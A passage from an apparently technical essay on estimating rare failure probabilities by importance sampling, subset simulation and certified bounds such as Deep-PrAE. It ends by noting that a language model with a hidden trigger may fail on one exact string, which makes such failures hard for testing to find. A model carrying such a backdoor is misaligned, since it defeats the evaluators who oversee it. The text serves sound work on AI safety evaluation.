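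Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, extend the rule to graded outcomes. The best proposal is proportional to p times the square root of the mean squared outcome on each case. To estimate it, they spend part of the budget on pilot runs and fit a regression that predicts the squared outcome from the case. They draw the remaining cases from the resulting proposal and use both sets of runs in the final estimate. If the regression has the right form, the best number of pilot runs grows in proportion to the 2/3 power of the total number of runs, so 1,000 times as many runs in total require only 100 times as many pilot runs. They applied the method to estimating a wind turbine's chance of failure over 50 years, using a simulator that takes about a minute to reproduce ten minutes of operation.

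### Mixing several guesses

A tester with several candidate proposals does not have to pick one. Suppose that there are 20 and that one of them, q̂₁, satisfies the ratio bound with a = 5. An equal mixture draws from it one time in 20, so for every case

q̂(x) ≥ q̂₁(x)/20 ≥ q(x)/100.

The mixture has a = 100 no matter how bad the other 19 guesses are, and the tester does not need to know which guess is the good one. But when the outcome depends only on the case, reaching a 10% standard error may take up to 9,900 tests instead of 400.

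Mixing can also produce a valid bound when none of the guesses gives one alone. One guess might put every test of the original delivery robot on icy floors, and another might put every test on flooded ones. Each misses part of the risk, but an equal mixture covers both with a = 1.6. The tester must compute each weight from the density of the whole mixture, whichever guess the case came from. Using only that guess's density would bring back the extreme weights that mixing removes.

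A *defensive mixture* includes p itself among the guesses. If a share δ of the draws comes from p, the weight bound is B = 1/δ. Hesterberg, who proposed the method, usually sets δ between 0.1 and 0.5. The mixture adds little error when the original proposal is good. In his test on a 1% tail probability, setting δ to 0.1 raised the mean squared error from 0.068 to 0.075 squared percentage points. Setting δ to 0.5 raised it to 0.13, which is still far below the error of plain sampling.

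For the robot's worse proposal, which neglects ice, a defensive share of 50% reduces the relative variance from about 6,400 to 1,400, still above the 999 of plain sampling. As a similar safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the predictor and using the estimate from plain sampling if it finds at least several failures. This requires at most twice as many tests as plain sampling alone.

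But a defensive mixture does not guarantee that a is small. If the original proposal misses some failures altogether, only the draws from p can find them, and the ratio for those failures is 1/(δμ). With δ = 0.1 and a failure probability μ of one in a million, that is 10 million. Suppose the original proposal misses all the failures and we take 10,000 draws from the mixture. About 1,000 of them come from p, and the chance that any of those fails is about 0.1%. If one does, its weight of about 10 gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the true value.

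### Reaching failures in stages

*Subset simulation*, a form of *multilevel splitting*, avoids the need for a proposal density. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it for structural engineering in 2001. It places the failures inside a series of larger and less rare sets of cases, F₁, F₂ and so on, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each set to the next:

μ = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂) × …

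A one-in-a-million failure then becomes six steps with a probability of one in ten each.

The tester draws cases from p, runs the system on them and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. The lowest score kept becomes the threshold. Each kept case starts a chain, which the tester extends by making a small random change to the latest case and accepting or rejecting the result. The rule for accepting changes keeps the cases distributed according to p, except that it rejects any case scoring below the threshold. Once the chains have refilled the sample, the tester again keeps the top 10%, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches the score that counts as a real failure.

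If the cases at each level were independent, estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability with a 10% standard error would take about 5,400 cases per level and 30,000 runs in total. For a failure probability of 10⁻¹², the total would be about four times as large. The total grows with the square of the number of levels, and therefore much more slowly than 1/μ.

The cases in a chain resemble the ones they came from, so the error is larger than it would be with independent cases. Helal and Elvira ran subset simulation on their 101-input funnel problem, using 50,000 cases per level and 275,000 runs in total. The estimates varied by 15%, whereas independent cases would have given about 3%.

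Subset simulation uses no importance weights, so it has no ratio bound to violate, but it can also miss failures. The chains reach failures only through cases with increasingly high scores. If one kind of failure is surrounded by low-scoring cases, the tester discards those cases in the early rounds, and the chains may never reach that failure. If the score is only pass or fail, the method has no intermediate levels, and the tester has to sample from p until a failure occurs.

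## How estimation error becomes variance or bias

None of these methods produces the risk distribution q exactly. If the proposal is a poor guess at where the failures are, the estimate is noisier, but running more tests reduces the noise. If the density used in the weights does not match the distribution the cases actually came from, the estimate converges to the wrong number, however many tests are run.

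In the delivery robot example, the proposal that neglects ice is a poor guess, so its estimates have high variance and a 10% standard error takes about 640,000 tests. The estimates still average to the true value of 0.001. If the tester draws cases from this proposal but mistakenly computes the weights from the better one, the estimate is biased and converges to 0.0007.

### Why a poor guess costs only variance

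Suppose a tester fits q̂ to pilot data and then makes n fresh draws from it. Once the pilot data are fixed, q̂ is a known distribution, so the estimate μ̂ has mean μ as long as q̂ covers every failure. If every q̂ that the pilot data could have produced covers every failure, μ̂ also has mean μ over all possible pilot samples. This argument requires that the tester know p(x) and q̂(x) and that the final draws be fresh.

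The variance follows from the same step. In general, it is the average variance for a given q̂ plus the variance of the averages. The averages all equal μ, so the second part is zero, and

variance of μ̂ = μ² E[χ²]/n,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between q and the fitted proposal. Neddermeyer gives this formula for a single fit. The expectation is over pilot samples, so a few bad fits can dominate it. If 99 pilot samples in 100 lead to a relative variance of 1 and the other leads to 10,000, the average is about 101. A tester who repeats the whole procedure will then usually see small errors and occasionally one a hundred times larger.

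The proposal must cover all failures for every possible pilot sample. When the histogram fitted to ten of the robot's falls leaves out flooded floors, the estimate settles 20% too low. This happens with 11% of pilot samples, so the average bias is only about 2%, but any one tester has a bias of either 20% or zero.

### Bounds for a fitted density

Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, work out how the error depends on two sample sizes. The tester fits a density to N pilot cases and then makes n draws from it. The bounds cover the average of any function under a target distribution, but the target can also be q itself, which is the relevant case here. They measure the quality of the fit by

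D = E ∫ |q̂(x) − q(x)| dx,

averaged over pilot samples. If D is 0.01, the two distributions place 0.5% of their probability differently on average. D is also at most the square root of twice the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a method that makes the divergence small makes D small too.

With the pilot cases drawn from q, the bound is

average error/μ ≤ (1/√n) (1 + (4nD)^(1/3))^(3/2).

For D = 0.01, this allows an average error of 42% after 100 draws and 24% after 10,000. As n grows, the allowed error levels off at 2√D, or 20%.

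For any one proposal that covers the failures, the error still goes to zero as n grows, so this floor is not a bias. The floor arises because q̂ can be close to q overall and still give very little weight to a small part of the risk, which may then take a huge number of draws to show up. A ratio bound rules this out, so the relative standard error is at most √((a−1)/n), with no floor.

The floor can be much lower for failure probabilities, because the weighted result f(x)p(x)/q(x) equals μ on every case drawn from q, which makes one of the inequalities in the proof unnecessary. Removing that inequality lowers the floor from 2√D to 2D, or 2% in the example, and the bound after 10,000 draws from 24% to about 5%.

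Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues prove that some error floor is unavoidable for a broad class of targets. Their example has two equally likely, narrow peaks at −1 and 3, and the tester wants the mean, which is 1. With probability 1/2ᴺ, all N pilot cases come from the left peak. The fitted density is then usually so narrow that the next n draws may well all be negative, in which case the estimate misses the true mean by at least 1. They make the peaks narrower for each larger n, so the average error never falls below a fixed amount. That amount shrinks like 1/2ᴺ, so it is tiny unless N is small.

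For a kernel density estimate with d input variables, the error is at most of order

n^(−1/2) + N^(−1/(d+4)).

Halving the second term takes 32 times as many pilot cases with one input and about 16,000 times as many with ten. These rates apply when the pilot cases are drawn independently, or from a Markov chain that has already settled into its long-run distribution. For a chain that starts elsewhere, the exponent becomes −1/(2d+4), and halving the term with ten inputs takes about 17 million times as many cases.

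Two assumptions limit how useful these rates are for rare failures. The N pilot cases must come from the target, and if the target is q, each one takes 1/μ plain tests on average. The bounds therefore apply only once the tester has found plenty of failures, perhaps with a chain like those in subset simulation. The rates also require a smooth target density, but for yes-or-no failures q usually drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the failure region, which is at 4.75 in the gust example. For one input, the standard calculation then gives a mean squared density error of order N^(−1/2) instead of N^(−4/5). The usual remedy, which the paper mentions, is to aim the pilot at a smoothed version of q.

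### How large the defensive share should be

The same paper analyses a defensive mixture, (1−δ)q̂ + δφ, where φ is a fixed distribution with heavy tails. Let S be the mean integrated squared error of the fit, E ∫ (q̂(x) − q(x))² dx. The variance of one weighted result is then at most

V + A√S/δ + Bδ/(1−δ).

V is the variance under direct sampling from the target, and A and B are constants that depend on φ and the problem. The middle term is the penalty for a bad fit, which shrinks as the defensive share δ grows. The last term is the penalty for taking draws from φ. For small δ, the sum is smallest when δ is about √(A√S/B), so δ should be proportional to the fourth root of S. If S, the squared error of the fit, falls to a sixteenth of its value, the tester should halve δ. For a kernel density estimate from independent pilot cases, δ should be proportional to N^(−1/(d+4)). Hesterberg instead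 suggests a fixed range of 0.1 to 0.5.

With this share, the average error is at most

(1/√n) (√V + a term of order N^(−1/(2d+8))).

The defence removes the floor on the error because φ puts some weight everywhere, so the tester can keep improving the estimate by adding final draws. Without it, the bound suggests making n proportional to N^(2/(d+4)). With one input, that could mean a million pilot cases for about 250 final draws, which the paper calls rather inefficient.

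If the target is q, V is zero and all the remaining error comes from the fit and the defence. The fit improves slowly when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, halving the last term takes about 270 million times as many pilot cases.

In a numerical example, the researchers estimated an ordinary average, not a rare event. The average was the mean of (x − 5)² under a Laplace distribution centred at 10, which has exponential tails, and its true value is 29.5. They fitted a Gaussian kernel density estimate and used a wide Cauchy distribution as the defensive distribution. They compared defensive shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 with the decreasing share 0.5·N^(−1/5), which is about 17% for N = 200, and repeated each setting 1,000 times.

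Without the defence, the estimates were unstable. Their variance is infinite for every N because the tails of a Gaussian fall off so much faster than those of a Laplace distribution, though they are still unbiased. A moderate share stabilised the estimates, and the decreasing share performed well across the settings.

### Counting the pilot runs in the result

The two-stage method of Chen and Choe also counts the pilot runs in the final estimate, each with a weight based on the distribution it actually came from. If m of the n runs are pilot runs, the variance has three parts:

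variance = V_min/n + mV₀/n² + (n−m)E_m/n².

Even the best possible proposal would leave a variance of V_min/n, because the outcomes are random. V₀ is the extra variance per pilot run from using the initial distribution, and E_m is the extra variance per later run from errors in the fitted regression. If the regression has the right form, E_m is at most of order 1/√m. A larger pilot sample therefore increases the part of the variance that comes from V₀ and reduces the part that comes from E_m. Balancing the two gives the two-thirds rule for the size of the pilot sample.

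If the regression has the wrong form, E_m never falls to zero. The estimate is still unbiased and still improves with more runs, but it never becomes as efficient as the best proposal. Kernel regression avoids this problem because it does not assume a particular form, but its error shrinks more slowly when there are more inputs. Chen and Choe advise against using it with more than four inputs.

In simulations where the failure probability was 0.5, a logistic regression of the wrong form did essentially no better than plain sampling. When the probability was 0.005, a logistic regression of the correct form and kernel regression each saved more than 90% of the runs. But with exponentially distributed inputs, kernel regression sometimes estimated probabilities above one, because it fitted the tail badly and produced unstable weights there.

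In the wind turbine example, two kinds of excessive load on a blade each had an estimated chance of about 1% in ten minutes of operation. Importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed by 92–95% for edgewise loads. For flapwise loads the reduction was only 49–69%, because the best proposal was not very different from p. With the parametric method, including the pilot runs reduced the standard error of the edgewise estimate from 0.00044 to 0.00036.

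Chen and Choe note that a tester could reduce the variance further by giving more weight to the more precise stage. But estimating the precision from the same draws can cause bias. A stage that happens to contain no failures has a sample variance of zero, so it looks perfectly precise and pulls the estimate to zero. *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling* (2018) describes a related problem, in which a poor proposal may produce only weights close to zero, making their sample variance tiny. Its remedy is to measure the spread of the weights around their true mean, 1, instead of the sample mean.

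### Errors that more testing cannot remove

Other errors change the number that the estimate settles on:

| Error | Where the estimate settles |
|---|---|
| The proposal gives no weight to a share s of the risk | (1−s)μ |
| The tester's p is wrong by a factor of at most c on failing cases | between μ/c and cμ |
| The weight on case x is wrong by a factor 1 + e(x) | μ times (1 + the average of e under q) |
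| The detector misses a share β of failures and flags a share α of safe cases | (1−β)μ + α(1−μ) |

The limit for a wrong p holds because the estimate's average value is Σ p(x)f(x), computed with the tester's version of p. If that version is between p/c and cp on every failing case, the sum is within a factor of c of its true value. When cases have many steps, c can become very large. An error of 1% per step, always in the same direction, compounds to a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000.

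The tester's p can be close to the true distribution overall and still be too inaccurate for estimating rare failures. If a system fails once in a million uses, p can leave out every failure while differing from the true distribution by only one part in 10,000 of the total probability.

Errors in the weights can cancel if they are as often too high as too low. But if a tester learns the logarithm of the weight from data, the errors can average zero on the logarithmic scale and the tester can still overestimate the risk. If these errors are normally distributed over the failures with a standard deviation of s, the estimate is too high by a factor of e^(s²/2), which is an overestimate of 13% for s = 0.5 and 65% for s = 1.

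An error in a normalising constant multiplies every weight, so it never cancels. In the method of Uesato and colleagues, the weight is Z/√f̂(x), so an estimate of Z that is 5% too high makes the risk estimate 5% too high. Estimating Z from a larger sample of predictions reduces this error.

Reusing the fitting data causes a less obvious error. Suppose the tester fits a kernel density estimate to some failures and then weights the same failures by p/q̂. Each failure is at the peak of its own kernel, so q̂ is too high there and the weight is too small. If a failure's own kernel doubles the fitted density there, its weight is half what it should be. As the kernels become narrower, the estimate goes to zero. Hesterberg warns of a similar bias when a tester chooses the proposal that minimises the variance estimated from existing draws. If the choice is flexible enough, the proposal that appears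 best puts all its probability on the cases already in the sample.

A faulty detector can distort the estimate more than any of these. Suppose the system fails once in a million uses and the detector wrongly flags one safe case in 10,000. Even if the detector never misses a real failure, the estimate converges to about 101 in a million. The tester could subtract the false-positive rate, but to get μ to within 10% they would have to know that rate to within 0.1% of its value.

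The error may not appear in every sample. If half of 10,000 draws come from p, about 5,000 of them are safe cases with weights close to 2. There is a 61% chance that none of these is a false alarm, in which case the estimate is about right. But each false alarm adds about 2/10,000 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true value.

A ratio bound helps catch these alarms. No real failure can have a weight above aμ, so an alarm with a weight near 2 is either false or evidence that the bound is wrong. The tester can examine the few alarms with large weights by hand, but this does not reveal failures the detector missed.

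### Truncating the weights

Sometimes a tester accepts a bias on purpose to reduce the variance. A common way is to replace every weight above some cap c with c. The average of the estimate becomes

Σ q̂(x) f(x) min(w(x), c) = μ − Σ p(x) f(x) (1 − c/w(x))₊,

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. For yes-or-no failures, the last sum is E_p[1_F(1 − c/w)₊], with 1_F equal to 1 on failing cases and 0 elsewhere. The bias is therefore always downwards, and it comes from the failures that the proposal underweights most.

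With the robot's worse proposal, icy floors have a weight of 8 and flooded floors have a weight far below 1. Capping the weights gives the following errors, as percentages of the true failure probability:

| Cap c | Bias | Standard error, 10,000 tests | Total error, 10,000 tests | Total error, 1 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 80% | 8% |
| 4 | −40% | 40% | 57% | 40% |
| 1 | −70% | 10% | 71% | 70% |

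The total error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and standard error. With 10,000 tests, a cap of 4 gives the smallest total error. With a million tests, that cap still leaves a bias of 40%, and the tester would do better without a cap. The cap should therefore rise with the number of tests.

A low cap also makes a bad estimate look reliable. With a cap of 1 and a million tests, repeated estimates differ by only about 1% of the true value, but all of them are about 70% too low. In Taylor's bandit method, the cap is harmless because it only changes the averages of arms that are already too dangerous to choose. When the goal is to estimate the failure probability itself, a cap is harmless only if no failure has a weight above it. A ratio bound guarantees this for any cap of at least aμ.

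### Dividing by the total weight

Self-normalising divides Σ f(xᵢ)w(xᵢ) by Σ w(xᵢ) instead of by n. This removes the need to know the normalising constant of p or q̂, but it introduces a bias that shrinks like 1/n and, for rare events, usually makes the variance much larger.

For the robot's better proposal, the ordinary estimate has a relative variance of 0.48. Self-normalising raises this to about 9.6 in large samples, so a 10% standard error takes about 960 tests instead of 48. The extra variance comes from the safe, dry floors. They make up 90% of p but only 10% of the tests, so the total weight depends heavily on how many of them appear. Hesterberg's formula gives a bias of about 8% of the true value after 100 tests.

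Small samples can produce much larger errors. There is a 3% chance that all of the robot's first ten tests end in a fall, and the estimate is then 1, a thousand times the true value.

Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the denominator. In the robot example, where the weights average 1, the minimum could be 5, half the number of tests. If the ten tests produced seven falls on ice and three on flooded floors, the estimate would be 0.0142/5 = 0.0028 instead of 1. The minimum rarely applies in large samples, so it barely affects their estimates. If the constant in p is unknown, the tester needs a rough estimate of it to choose the minimum.

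Another solution is to estimate the numerator and denominator separately. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) notes that a self-normalised estimate cannot reach zero variance even with the best proposal, whereas separate estimates can bring the variance arbitrarily close to zero. A proposal aimed at the failures works well for the numerator but gives little information about the denominator, which is the total weight, so each part benefits from its own proposal.

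### When a fitted density beats the true one

The weights normally use the density that the cases were drawn from. But Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi (2007), in *Importance Sampling Via the Estimated Sampler*, prove that using a density fitted to the final draws instead can lower the variance in large samples, even when the tester knows the true density.

The robot's first ten tests illustrate why. They included two flooded floors, as expected, but only four icy ones instead of five, so the estimate was 0.00084. If the tester replaces the true shares of 0.5 and 0.2 with the observed shares of 0.4 and 0.2, the weights become 0.0008/0.4 = 0.002 and 0.0002/0.2 = 0.001, and the estimate is

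(4 × 0.002 + 2 × 0.001)/10 = 0.001,

which is exactly right. The fitted density corrects for the accidental shortage of icy floors. In this example, the estimate is exact whenever both kinds of failing floor appear in the sample. One of them is missing about 11% of the time, and the estimate is then too low. The root mean square error over repeated samples of ten is about 7%, compared with 22% for the true density.

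The general argument uses regression. Suppose the sampling density comes from a family q̂_θ with finitely many parameters θ, which the tester fits by maximum likelihood. The *score* is the derivative of ln q̂_θ(x) with respect to θ, and its average is zero under the true θ. In large samples, using the fitted θ is equivalent to subtracting from each weighted result the part that a linear regression on the score predicts. This leaves the average unchanged and can only reduce the variance.

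Refitting the proposal to the draws reduces the variance more when the score better predicts the weighted results. In the one-sided gust example, the proposal is a normal distribution centred at 4.75 and the relative variance is 5.4. Refitting the centre lowers the variance by less than 1%, and refitting the spread as well lowers it by about 9%.

The result requires the true sampling density to belong to the fitted family. If it does not, the fitted weights can be wrong on average, and the error becomes a bias again. The result also holds only for large samples, so it does not help when a kind of failure is missing from the draws.

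A more flexible version weights each case using a kernel density estimate made from only the other cases, which avoids the problem with reused data. *Black-box Importance Sampling* (2016) describes Delyon and Portier's result that this can make the error shrink faster than 1/√n. The improvement depends on how smooth the sampling density and p(x)f(x) are, which is another difficulty for yes-or-no failures, since f jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region.

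## Missed failures and estimates that are too low

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in nearly every run. In the two-sided gust example, tilting towards only one side consistently gave estimates of half the true value, and the error can be much larger.

Suppose the system now fails when the gust X, which has a standard normal distribution, is at least 4 or at most −3. The tester knows only about the failures at 4 and above, so they draw test cases from a normal distribution centred at 4.

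| | X ≥ 4 | X ≤ −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in use | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of the risk | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Probability per test | 0.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Average weight | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1 billion |

The true failure probability is 1.38 × 10⁻³. With 10,000 tests, the estimate is almost always close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 44 times too low. Only one in 78 million sets of 10,000 tests contains an input below −3. In that set, the input typically has a weight so large that the estimated probability is in the tens of thousands or more, although no probability can exceed 1. The average over all 78 million sets is correct.

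Plain sampling would do much better here, because 10,000 ordinary tests would produce about 14 failures. But suppose we double both thresholds, to 8 and −6, and centre the proposal at 8. The true failure probability is now about one in a billion, so failures are too rare for plain sampling to find. The typical importance sampling estimate is 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, too low by a factor of 1.6 million.

### A theorem on undetected underestimation

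Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that the same thing happens in a whole family of problems. In this family, the system fails when X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred at γ. The example above has γ = 4 and k = 3/4. As γ increases and failures become rarer:

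- The true relative variance grows exponentially.
- If the number of tests n grows only like a power of γ, the estimate settles near P(X ≥ γ), which leaves out every failure on the other side. The chance that it differs from P(X ≥ γ) by more than a fraction ε is of order γ/(nε²).
- The relative variance that the tester calculates from the draws grows only in proportion to γ, again except with a probability of order γ/(nε²).

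In the example, the true relative variance is about 3.9 trillion, compared with 723 for plain sampling, but the relative variance estimated from the draws is only about 4.5. After 10,000 tests, the tester would report a standard error of 2%, although the true value is about 2,000 of those standard errors above the estimate.

A sample of 10,000 could not show a relative variance in the trillions, because for n non-negative results the mean square divided by the squared mean is never more than n. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021), is therefore uninformative. It bounds the observed relative variance only by a multiple of n², and any sample that contains a failure satisfies that bound. The bound in the longer paper is proportional to γ and does show how convincing a bad estimate can look.

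An estimate can be close to the truth even when its true variance is huge. If the system fails when X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −8, the failures below −8 make up only about 2 parts in 100 billion of the risk. The true relative variance is still about 280 billion, but almost every estimate from 10,000 tests is within a few per cent of the truth.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* shows that, with too few draws, an estimate is either zero or close to the probability of only the failures that the proposal can reach with that many draws. In the gust example, 10,000 draws rarely go below −1, and reaching −3 takes about 780 billion draws on average.

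### What the usual checks show

Testers have several standard ways to judge an importance-sampling estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis call the most obvious one, the sample variance, inherently unreliable for deciding whether an estimate has converged. Another is the effective sample size, n/(1 + χ²), which testers usually estimate from the weights of the draws:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

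*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that this number lies between 1, when one draw has all the weight, and n, when all the weights are equal. It only approximates a more meaningful quantity that testers cannot compute.

As a third check, the tester fits a Pareto-type distribution to the largest weights and estimates its shape, k̂, which is higher when extreme weights are more common. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), the weights have finite variance if the true shape is below 0.5. Estimates remain usable up to a k̂ of about 0.7 if the tester also smooths the largest weights, and are unreliable above that. The paper recommends running the check on the weights alone and again on the weights multiplied by the quantity of interest, here f(x).

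For 10,000 draws in the gust example, these checks typically give:

| Check | On f × weight | On all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative variance | 4.5 | above 500 |
| Effective sample size | about 1,800 | below 20 |
| Pareto shape k̂ | about −1 | well above 0.7 |

The column for f × weight looks excellent. It has no extreme values, because all the failures in the sample are above 4, where the weight is at most e⁻⁸.

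The alarming values in the column for all weights would be the same if the system failed only above 4, even though the estimate would then be accurate to about 2%. The large weights belong to safe inputs around 0 and 1, which contribute nothing to the estimate. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) makes a related criticism of the effective sample size, which can help judge a proposal but does not measure the accuracy of a particular estimate.

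*Pareto smoothing* has the same weakness when a distribution has several peaks. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) gives an example with 80% of the probability in a peak around 0 and 20% in a peak around 3. A single normal distribution fitted to one of the peaks matches its shape perfectly, so every draw has the same weight (0.8 or 0.2, depending on the peak). k̂ is then zero, which indicates an excellent approximation even though the other peak has been missed entirely. The paper calls such checks local because they depend only on the regions the approximation reaches.

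Comparing several runs of the same method does not solve the problem either, because runs that all miss the same region can still agree with each other. The independence Metropolis–Hastings algorithm builds a chain of cases by drawing them from a fixed proposal and using their weights to accept or reject them. A common check, called R̂, compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that both accurate and inaccurate simulations have a substantial chance of passing this check.

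### Why the draws cannot certify coverage

A better statistic would not reliably reveal the error. A second system that fails only above 4 would produce the same test data as the gust system as long as no draw fell below −3. For 10,000 draws, the chance that the data differ is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. So any check that accepts the accurate estimate for the second system 95% of the time must also accept the bad estimate for the gust system at least 94.999998% of the time.

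Let m be the probability that one draw lands among the missed failures. A check based on n draws can tell the two systems apart with probability at most nm. The tester therefore needs about 1/m draws to detect the problem reliably, which is also about how many it takes to see one of the missed failures.

A ratio bound would rule out this situation, but the draws can only disprove such a bound. In the gust example, no finite a is valid because the weight grows without limit as X falls, yet the largest weight among the observed failures is only about 1 in 3,000.

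Yang and colleagues found the same problem when they considered training a proposal to reduce χ², the divergence between the true distribution of failures and the proposal's. The failures that contribute most to χ² are those the proposal produces least often, so the estimate of χ² is least reliable when the proposal covers the failures worst. In a small artificial example, their proposal concentrated on one side of the failure region. Most batches of draws missed the other side completely and gave estimates of χ² far below its true value. In the gust example, χ² is about 2 trillion, but a typical sample gives an estimate of 1.8.

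Yang and colleagues preferred the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(q̂_F/q) over failures drawn from the proposal, where q̂_F is the proposal conditioned on failure. In their example, estimates of this divergence were close to its true value. However, q is p divided by μ on the failing cases, so computing the divergence requires knowing μ. For the gust system, the true divergence is 5.3, but a tester who replaces μ with the low estimate from the same draws gets 1.5. Yang and colleagues do not claim that a small reverse divergence guarantees coverage.

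### Cross-checks from outside the sample

A tester therefore needs information from outside the proposal under test, such as a second proposal built independently. If another tester centres a proposal at −3, the typical estimate is 1.35 × 10⁻³, which is 43 times the first tester's. Both testers would report small errors, so the disagreement shows that at least one of them has missed something. The higher estimate is probably closer to the truth, because missed failures make a typical estimate too low.

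An equal mixture of the two proposals has a ratio bound of about 16, and 740 tests give a standard error of 10%. *Yes, but Did It Work?* suggests starting a fitting method from several widely scattered points when it tends to settle on one peak.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may have missed the same failures. Arief and colleagues tested methods on a system with two inputs and two dominating points, each the most likely failure in its region. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of these points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although their reported error was less than 5% in most settings. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. A tester who compared only these two methods would have found that they roughly agreed.

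Testers can also check the method with planted failures whose probability is known. A colleague could secretly change the gust system so that it also fails between −2.9 and −2.8, a range that occurs about 7 times in 10,000 uses. The tester would then build a new proposal and estimate the failure probability again. If the estimate does not rise by roughly 7 in 10,000, the method has missed the planted failure and may have missed real ones nearby.

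Passing this test is informative only if the planted failures are about as hard to find as the real ones. If the colleague planted a failure between 3 and 3.5, the proposal centred at 4 would find it easily and still miss everything below −3. Planting many different failures helps. By the rule of three, a method that finds all of 30 randomly chosen ones probably misses no more than 10% of failures of that kind, but it could still miss any share of other kinds.

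The tester can also report an upper bound on the failure probability alongside the estimate. The rule of three gives such a bound without assuming anything about where the failures are, but for very rare failures, a useful bound requires an assumption about the shape of the failure region.

### Deep-PrAE: sampling a region that contains every failure

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (*Deep-PrAE*), assumes what they call *orthogonal monotonicity*. If all inputs are positive and larger values are more extreme, this means that a system that fails on one case must also fail on every case that is at least as extreme in every input. For example, a car that crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes at a certain rate must also crash when that vehicle brakes harder and nothing else changes.

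If the system passes a test at x, it must also pass in every case that is no more extreme than x in any input. These cases fill a box with one corner at x and the opposite corner at zero. Every failure must therefore lie outside the boxes for all the passed tests.

Applied separately to positive and negative gusts, the assumption prevents the error in the example. If the system has passed tests at 3.9 and −2.9, every failure must come from a gust above 3.9 or below −2.9. The probability of such a gust, 1.91 × 10⁻³, is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability, and it is 39% higher than the true value. A lack of tests on negative gusts made the ordinary estimate too low, but it raises this upper bound to at least 50%, because no negative gust is then known to be safe.

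With many inputs, the region outside the boxes has a jagged edge and needs a very large number of dominating points. Deep-PrAE therefore replaces it with a smoother region that contains it:

1. Run the system on an initial set of cases and record which ones fail. Any search method can supply these cases, including one that misses some of the failures.
2. Train a neural network to give failing cases higher scores than safe ones.
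3. Set the threshold as high as possible while making sure that every case scoring below it lies inside one of the boxes. The region at or above the threshold then contains every failure.
4. Find the dominating points of that region by solving a series of optimisation problems. This is possible because the network is piecewise linear, so flat surfaces bound the region.
5. Draw cases from a mixture of tilted distributions, one for each dominating point, and estimate the probability of the whole region.

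The final step needs no more runs of the system, because the network determines whether a case is in the region. If the network classifies poorly, the region is larger than necessary and the bound is looser but still valid.

Arief and colleagues call the resulting guarantee a *relaxed efficiency certificate*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is no lower than (1 − ε)μ, and the number of draws required grows only like a power of ln(1/μ). The certificate limits underestimation but not overestimation. A similar procedure, using a region inside the failure region, gives a lower bound, so the tester can see the gap between the two bounds.

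In the two-input test, the initial cases came from the same single-normal version of the cross-entropy method that had missed one of the dominating points. Deep-PrAE's bounds still enclosed the true probability at every level of rarity, including one where the probability was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. Using the boxes directly, without a neural network, gave upper bounds up to a hundred times looser.

The second test was harder for methods that rely on dominating points. The system had five inputs and failed whenever they lay outside a ball, so every point on the ball's surface was a dominating point. The failure probability in the main setting was about 10⁻⁸. The cross-entropy method underestimated this probability even with mixtures of 25, 50 or 75 normal distributions, yet its reported errors were small. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds. In a third test, on a random walk of ten steps, its upper bounds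 were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

The last test simulated a self-driving car following a human driver for 60 seconds. The human driver's behaviour depended on 15 random actions, and the car crashed if the gap closed completely. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points in one setting, compared with 5,644 for the boxes alone. Arief and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 simulations would be enough to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, and that these would take 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. The 1,000 simulations estimate the bound with a relative sampling error of around 1%, which does not include the difference between the bound and the true probability.

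Nobody knew the true crash probability, so the validity of these bounds depends on monotonicity. The researchers checked this for five of the 15 inputs by plotting crashes against pairs of them while holding the other inputs constant. The plots looked monotone, but they cover only a small part of the possible cases, and the paper describes the driving task only as close to monotone. The comparison also suggested that two other methods, cross-entropy with a single normal distribution and multilevel splitting, had underestimated the risk. Their estimates were stable, but cross-entropy with a mixture of 64 normal distributions gave a higher one.

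Each safe test rules out less as the number of inputs increases. If two cases have 15 independent inputs drawn from the same distributions, the chance that the first is less extreme than the second in all of them is 1 in 32,768. The method also requires a known input distribution that it can tilt. If a system is not monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that makes the system monotone, but they do not show how to guarantee this.

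Prompts for a language model have no obvious ordering of this kind. Changing one word can turn a dangerous prompt into a harmless one, and a system with a hidden trigger may fail on one exact string but not on any similar one.

### Triggers that nobody can guess

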